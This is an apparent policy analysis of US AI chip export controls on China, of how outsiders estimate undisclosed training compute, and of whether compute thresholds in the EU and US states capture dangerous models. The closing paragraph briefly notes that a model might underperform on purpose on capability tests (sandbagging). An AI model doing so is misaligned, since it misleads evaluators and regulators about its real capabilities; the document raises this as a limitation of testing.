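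Stockpiling makes an export control look ineffective at first. Epoch AI estimates that before the December 2024 rule took effect, Chinese companies had gathered more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. An analyst who compared Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would probably have found little effect, because the stockpile had not yet run out.

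Beijing's own restrictions are harder to account for. The Institute for Progress reports that after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another reduced Nvidia chip. Low sales after July 2025 were therefore partly China's choice. But Beijing may have made that choice because Washington had shown that it could cut off supplies, in which case part of the drop is an indirect effect of the controls.

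In January 2025, the United States also published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule, the first to cover renting computing capacity. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

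Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see.

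The first reports of the rule's effects came within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to chips, and that data centres in Asia had spare capacity. The spare capacity is the more direct evidence, since it suggests that Chinese customers had left or were holding back. The article also says that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months, but that estimate includes the effect of the distillation crackdown. Artificial Analysis, whose index the article uses to compare models, had changed its methodology in the same period, and the new tests lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

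### What $18 billion of H20 chips bought

The H20 allows a rough calculation of what one rule cost China. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of these chips between their introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100e. They paid about $82,000 for each H100e. At Epoch AI's price range for an H100 sold in 2024, the same money would have bought:

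- $18 billion ÷ $32,000 ≈ 560,000 H100e
- $18 billion ÷ $25,000 = 720,000 H100e

On this basis, the controls deprived China of 340,000 to 500,000 H100e. The shortfall is still large if we assume a higher price per chip. SpaceXAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), or $35,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 510,000 H100e, more than twice what China got.

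The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls. They might have spent more, because the H100 offered better value, or less, because some were probably buying H20s early in case the US government banned the chip. Nvidia would also have needed another half a million H100s to sell them. If it would have diverted those from American customers, the controls left more chips for the United States as well as denying them to China.

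The choice of unit affects the estimate even more than the spending assumption does. If each H20 counts as one H100, as it arguably should for running finished models, the $18 billion bought the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, at least twice as many as the same money would have bought in actual H100s. The export rule that led to the H20 made training much more expensive for Chinese developers but may have done little to stop them from serving users.

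The controls may also have reduced how many chips China could buy by raising the price of smuggled ones. Epoch AI says these chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese buyers paid that much for 660,000 smuggled H100e, Epoch's median estimate, the same money would have bought 990,000 to 1.3 million at ordinary prices. So even where the controls failed to stop smuggling, they may have reduced China's purchases by 330,000 H100e or more.

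### The licence figures released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licence data that are normally confidential. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese customers, and BIS approved 879,868. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as slightly more, so the requests exceeded the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had at the end of 2025.

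The 3.4 million figure is the best public evidence of how many American chips Chinese companies would buy if they could, but it is uncertain. It could be too high because ByteDance, Tencent and Didi appear as customers of both Nvidia and AMD, and they may have wanted chips from either supplier, not both. It could be too low because requests that sellers thought hopeless never reached BIS, which has said that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, according to VnExpress.

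The approvals are a better guide to American policy than to Chinese supply. Several customers were cleared to buy exactly 75,000 chips from a supplier, which looks more like a ceiling than an estimate of need. Outlook India lists four approved buyers that the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. They account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. That is relevant to how carefully BIS reviewed the applications, but it doesn't show that the Chinese armed forces would have used the chips.

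Chips approved for export may never be shipped. BIS licences generally last four years, and companies leave many partly unused. According to an earlier release, Huawei's suppliers received licences worth $61 billion in about six months. Mathur reports that the November disclosure marks the large orders as "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping.

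If deliveries stayed that low, the January loosening had added almost nothing to China's compute by the time of the release, and its critics and defenders were arguing about chips that had mostly not been delivered. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters report that Congress already has a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. A public version that included monthly deliveries and the reason each time a customer declined its chips would show how much of the shortfall Beijing caused.

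### Huawei and the two kinds of control

Critics often say that the controls have handed China's market to Huawei. Jordamøn (2026), in the newsletter AI Central, notes that Beijing now blocks the chips Washington spent years deciding whether to sell, while Huawei's replacements enter mass production. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose 14-fold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. This period starts just before the October 2023 rule, so the timing is consistent with the critics' claim.

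Timing alone is weak evidence that the controls sped up Chinese chip production, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) claims only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says China was already pursuing self-reliance and restricting foreign companies as domestic ones improved. Huawei would presumably have grown without the controls, though perhaps more slowly.

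The term "export controls" also covers two policies with opposite effects on Huawei. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many it can make. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC fits half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

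Forecasts of Huawei's output suggest that the limits on supply matter more for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, against 23 million H100e from Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Only about 240,000 of the chips would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

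Other forecasts are similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire puts Huawei's computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates 1% to 2% for 2026, but it compares Huawei with all American production. David Feith's June 2026 testimony expresses this estimate as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips for Huawei, against 6.89 million for American production.

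Huawei looks better on some other measures. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, and it can partly make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them. If Chinese memory production grows much faster than expected, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, although Nvidia's output will have grown by then.

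Huawei's expected output for 2026 happens to match the number of chips BIS licensed, about 880,000. Even if every Ascend chip existed only because of the controls, that output would replace about a quarter of what Chinese customers asked to buy in six months. The Institute for Progress therefore argues that American sales would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's chips. The argument holds as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes.

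Critics of the export controls have a better case over the longer term. Epoch AI describes how Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix, making the chips more attractive to other developers. So far, the switch has been difficult. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The controls are setting Chinese developers back now but may help Huawei improve its products, and it is too early to know which effect will be larger.

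### How far behind Chinese models are

Defenders of the controls often point to the American lead in models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, trail leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

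Stanford's 2026 AI Index reached a different verdict. It said that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Such scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference has a meaning. Adding 1,000 points to both would shrink the percentage without changing anything about the models. On the usual chess formula, a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

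1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, where an older model may already do well enough, but it is compatible with a lag of several months on harder work.

The gap between American and Chinese models has more than one cause, so measuring it does not show how much the export controls have changed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how the Institute for Progress has tried to separate two of the causes, compute and distillation. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Past improvements from added compute suggest that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, that distillation shortens the lead by about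 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling adds 3.25 months, which gives a rough way to convert chips into months of lead. The table applies this conversion to the H20 loss, using China's 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, and to other changes, using the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million for late 2026. These estimates leave out distillation.

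| Change in China's compute | China's compute is multiplied by | Change in the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers what the H20 rule cost it | 1.12–1.18 | 2 to 3 weeks shorter |
| Receives all the chips BIS approved | 1.19 | 0.8 months shorter |
| Receives all the chips requested | 1.74 | 2.6 months shorter |
| Loses the million H100e it rents abroad | 0.78 | 1.2 months longer |

These changes are small for such large numbers of chips. The estimates may be too low for rented chips, which matter disproportionately for training. The calculation also counts only a lead in models as an advantage. But a country with half the compute can run only half as many copies of a given model, however recent it is.

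The effect of the export controls is also hard to separate from that of limited capital. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan blamed both for the compute shortage at Chinese labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Goldman Sachs projected that the big American cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5, according to Live Trading News.

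If Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices but still spent only $102 billion, the compute ratio would be 7.5 instead of 16, and the lead before distillation would be 9.4 months instead of 13. On those assumptions, the controls account for about 3.6 months of the lead and the difference in spending accounts for the rest. This is only an illustration, because the investment figures include buildings and ordinary servers, and Chinese companies might well invest more if they were free to buy the best chips. But it shows how easily one can credit the controls with a lead that would mostly exist without them.

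The split between compute and distillation is also uncertain, because one observed gap cannot determine both the lead from compute and how much of it distillation recovers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1. By the same logarithmic rule, that gives a lead of 10.3 months, and distillation would need to recover only 3.8 months to leave the same 6.5-month gap. ChinaTalk also estimates that public release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American developers use their best models internally before releasing them.

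Anthropic reports that its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. The Institute for Progress's estimate would gain strong support if Chinese models now fell another six months behind while their developers' compute stayed the same. But their compute is unlikely to stay the same, because the limits on remote access arrived only weeks after the defences.

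### What would separate the two cases

The claim that the controls hold China back depends on evidence that Chinese companies would have bought many more American chips without them. The licence requests are some evidence of this, as are reports, mentioned by Live Trading News, of more than $35 billion in orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for the RTX PRO 5500, an Nvidia product that complies with the controls. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation. It competes with those developers, so its view is weaker evidence than the order books of Chinese cloud companies from before each rule, which would show how much the companies had planned to buy.

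Showing that the controls help Huawei would require different evidence, namely that customers moved to Ascend because they could not get Nvidia chips and would stay if they could. Purchase contracts from a period when both were on sale would help, but only if Beijing was not pressing customers to buy Chinese chips, or if that pressure was at least known. American Affairs describes a similar pressure further up the supply chain, where Chinese chipmakers must use more domestic tools. If officials would have ordered these purchases anyway, they cannot be attributed to the controls.

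The November rule could provide a cleaner comparison than earlier rules because it sets a threshold at about 750 H100s. Researchers could compare Chinese companies renting slightly more than that with those renting slightly less, before and after February 2027, when existing operators will have to hold licences. Both groups would face the same distillation defences and the same policies in Beijing. Some customers will reduce their contracts to stay below the threshold, and a cluster of contracts at 700 to 750 H100s would be a measure of this avoidance. The results would apply more to small developers than to ByteDance, and researchers would need the rental contracts, which the cloud companies hold.

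## Estimating the training compute of models whose developers do not disclose it

Unlike export controls, which apply to chips, compute thresholds apply to the models trained on those chips. Testing whether a threshold covers the riskiest models requires knowing how dangerous each model is and how much compute was used to train it. Developers know their own totals, but outside researchers mostly have to estimate them.

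### Which models lack a figure

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public records of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found a training compute figure for 43. All 35 open-weight systems had one, but 19 of the 27 closed systems, which the public cannot download, did not. None of the closed systems in the sample that were released in 2026 had a figure.

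Costa chose the systems partly for the records they had, so these shares describe only the sample, not the whole industry. Fewer developers probably disclosed their compute than 43 suggests, because most of the figures come from Epoch AI's data, which include estimates.

Records of what models can do have the opposite gap. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Costa found horizons for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven of these also had a compute figure, and all 19 closed systems without a compute figure had a horizon.

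Whether a compute figure exists for a model depends on whether the model is closed and when it came out. Gaps of this kind can bias a fitted trend, whereas random gaps would only make it less precise. A line fitted to the 43 known systems describes mostly open models, but an analyst would be using it to estimate the compute of closed ones. If closed developers can reach the same benchmark score with half the compute, the line would overestimate their compute by a factor of two. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then seem to have used 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Adding more open models would make the line look more precise without removing the error.

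Leaving out the models without compute figures also hides how little is known. If all eight closed systems with a figure were above some threshold, the share of closed systems above it could be anything from 30% to 100%, depending on the 19 without one.

Research on the link between compute and performance faces the same shortage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) starts from a standard relationship between a model's benchmark error and its training compute:

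log(error) = b × log(compute) + a

Most of the paper's data come from a leaderboard of open-weight models. The amounts of training data were collected by hand, and few figures were found for large proprietary models. The paper also excludes reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, because its data don't cover that computation. Its results therefore may not hold for the reasoning models that matter most to a regulator today.

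### Counting operations or chip time

Where a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, an analyst can count the operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the 6. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

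The alternative to counting operations is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is usually a guess.

For Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, there is enough information to use both methods. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens using 1.72 million hours of chip time. Epoch AI gets these results:

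- Operations: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Hardware: 1.72 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two figures differ by 9%, and they would match if utilisation had been about 43.5% instead of 40%. Few models can be checked this way. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%) and this kind of utilisation for only 63.

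A single undisclosed detail can greatly change an estimate. MedBERT's developers said they had trained the medical language model for a week on one chip, but not which number format they had used. Epoch AI says that this alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. For closed models, an analyst may have only a remark about cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range covers almost the whole gap between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's threshold of 10²⁶.

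Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, using 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and running time. Its central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either way would give a range of 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes both thresholds.

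### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the hardware, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from the model's test results:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the compute.
3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, reads off the compute, and takes the median across benchmarks.

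A simple curve of this kind, with C for training compute and the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀ C − m)))

where m sets the compute at which models score 50% and k sets how steeply scores rise. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

With invented values of m = 25 and k = 2, a score of 80% implies 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 95% implies 3.0 × 10²⁶, and 97% implies 5.5 × 10²⁶. Near the top of a benchmark, two extra points almost double the estimate, so a few faulty test questions could move a model's estimate across a threshold.

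Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute by hiding the true figures and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Because the test requires known compute, it can't measure the errors for closed models. Epoch AI tried to reduce this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since closed models were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

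The method also becomes less reliable over time, because developers learn to get better results from the same compute. Epoch AI didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating, because the result would probably have been too high. Epoch AI also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because the extra computation they do when answering raises their scores.

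Researchers cannot use compute figures inferred from benchmark scores to test whether compute predicts capability. The analyst assumed that relationship to get the figures, so plotting scores against them will reproduce the assumed curve. Epoch AI says that such estimates should be excluded from this kind of analysis, and labels them in its database so that researchers can filter them out.

The circularity hides the cases that matter for a compute threshold, namely dangerous models that fall below it. Suppose a developer uses unusually good data to train a very capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold. An analyst might estimate 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its high scores. If the model's capabilities are dangerous, it is a false negative, but the analyst's table would show that the threshold caught it.

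### A cluster of 20,000 H100s

Suppose that journalists learn that a developer trained its new model on 20,000 H100s, and that the run probably lasted between 60 and 120 days at 25% to 50% utilisation. At an H100's 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the lowest estimate is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × (60 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.25 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Length of run | 25% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
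|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 120 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |

Every value in the range is above the EU's threshold, which is enough to conclude that the EU's extra duties apply. The model is very probably below California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the estimate doesn't settle this, because the top of the range is 4% above that threshold. If all running times and utilisation rates in these ranges are equally likely, the chance that the run exceeded 10²⁶ is about 1 in 400.

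That conclusion depends on the number format. If the developer trained in 8 bits, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieved the same utilisation, the range becomes 5.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶, and the chance of exceeding California's threshold is about two in three. But a developer might achieve lower utilisation in 8 bits, or use that format for only part of the training. Even so, an analyst who could ask this developer only one question should probably ask about the number format.

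The number of chips is often uncertain as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. The size of a cluster also doesn't show whether the developer used all of it for one model.

### Compute that is hard to count

The compute used in a final training run on a fixed body of text is the easiest part of a model's training compute to estimate, but developers now do much of their work before and after that run.

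In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and is trained on the ones that score well. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The developer then has the model generate 2 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token, and trains it on all of them, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. An outsider who knew the model's exact size and original training data, but not about the reinforcement learning, would wrongly estimate that it was below the threshold.

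In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. According to thezvi's reading of the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure after almost three years, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning. Similar scores don't imply similar compute, because a more efficient developer can reach the same score with less. The measure also varies with how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

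Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, makes it unclear what counts as training compute. The usual formula includes the compute used to train on this text but not the compute used to generate it. If a model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example above, generating them took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including that compute would put the example over the EU's threshold even without reinforcement learning.

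Developers also spend compute on experiments and on runs that they abandon. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Counting the final model's operations leaves this compute out, but a hardware estimate may include it by accident if the analyst assumes that a cluster spent months on a single run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their compute among uses, and that governments set up confidential reporting of it. Such records could show how much compute goes to experiments.

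Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, is often done by a different company from the one that trained the original. Epoch AI's database lists an original model for 709 of its entries but has a fine-tuning compute figure for only 260. Fine-tuning often uses little compute, but someone still has to decide whether each variant is a new model and whether to count the original's compute toward its total.

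When a developer uses distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers, counting operations gives the small model's own training compute but omits the compute used to train the larger one. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to overstate the small model's compute, because it performs like a model trained with more. A large gap between the two estimates may therefore indicate distillation, though unusually good data or better algorithms would produce the same gap.

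### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the list stops in mid-2025. To compile it, Epoch AI examined recent releases from the developers with the most hardware, models with high scores on public leaderboards, and popular downloads. It has no compute estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they are above the threshold. It thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55.

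Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶. Grok-3, from SpaceXAI (then called xAI), is at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative and says the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Grok-3 is therefore the only model on the list estimated to be clearly above California's threshold.

The list omits models that developers never announced and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. Epoch AI had to judge video models by the quality of their output. It included OpenAI's Sora, for instance, because people preferred its videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI had more compute.

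Information about more recent models is scarce. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, some developer would have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

Either growth in training compute had slowed or the public record had missed the largest runs. Transformer's reporting supports the first explanation, since companies were investing heavily in efficiency and Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. But Costa's audit found no compute figure for any closed 2026 release in its sample, so a much larger run could easily have gone unrecorded. Both explanations may be partly right.

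Two forecasts from spring 2025 give some idea of how many models will exceed compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and the number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above both thresholds at the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
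| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103–306 |

If Epoch AI's central forecast grew at a steady rate between its two dates, it would reach about 120 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. Under either forecast, a regulator can reasonably expect the number of these models to grow from a handful to dozens or more.

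Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that set records or are widely used. It counts models built on the same original training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count once. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Epoch AI's projections are also based only on notable models with a known compute figure, which in 2023 were 44 out of 70. It expected this to make little difference, because the number with a figure had been growing faster than the total. But the closed models of 2026 were released without compute figures, at least in Costa's sample. The forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027 therefore can't be checked against public records, even after that date.

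## Testing whether compute thresholds catch the riskiest models

Even a complete list of training compute figures would not show whether a threshold covers the riskiest models, because there is very little evidence on how dangerous the models below the threshold are.

### Thresholds in force, planned and revoked

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, how they would protect the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024, so that figure was meant for future models. The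 order is no longer in force. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a newer order from the Trump administration creates a voluntary scheme with no compute figure and leaves the definition of a frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or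 after an alert from a scientific panel, according to its *Article 51*.

California, New York and Illinois all use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes another purpose, producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. New York adopted the same thresholds as California (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois added yearly outside audits (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

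| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Signed October 2023, since rescinded | Report training plans, security and red-teaming results |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents within 15 days |
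| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Most duties start 1 January 2028 | Similar, with yearly independent audits |

In all three states the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described the US compute threshold as above the frontier of the time and the EU threshold as at the frontier. Training runs have since grown, and the EU threshold is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The AI Act still defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today could exceed the threshold without meeting that definition. The Commission can update the threshold.

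### Sorting models into four groups

Any threshold divides models into four groups:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Caught | False alarm |
| Below the threshold | False negative | Rightly left alone |

The main test of a threshold is the share of dangerous models it catches:

share caught = dangerous models above the threshold ÷ all dangerous models

Developers and regulators also care about what share of covered models are false alarms, because checking them costs money. The preamble to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, which implies that false alarms and missed risky models should both be rare.

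Placing a model in the table requires its training compute and a judgment about its danger, and the judgment is usually missing. Even if one accepts METR's time horizons as a measure of danger, all seven systems in Costa's audit with both a time horizon and a compute figure are closed, so they can't show whether dangerous open-weight models fall below a threshold.

Whether a threshold misses a risky model also depends on which harms count. California's law is about catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) covers disinformation, sexual extortion and fraud with cloned voices. A small model that helps thousands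 of separate fraudsters would be a false negative by Puri's standard but not by California's.

### Four measures of danger

Developers' own capability thresholds most closely match the harms that lawmakers worry about. California requires large developers to define which capabilities could make a model catastrophic, test for them and publish a summary of the results. But each company writes its own definitions, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model. The requirement also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so even honest results can reveal models that the compute threshold flagged unnecessarily, but not dangerous models that it missed.

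A government evaluator could run the same tests on every developer's models, including small ones. Heim and Koessler warn that small differences in how testers word their requests can change the results a good deal, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might do badly on purpose. Researchers call both sandbagging. An agency with few staff will start with the best-known models, most of which are above the thresholds.

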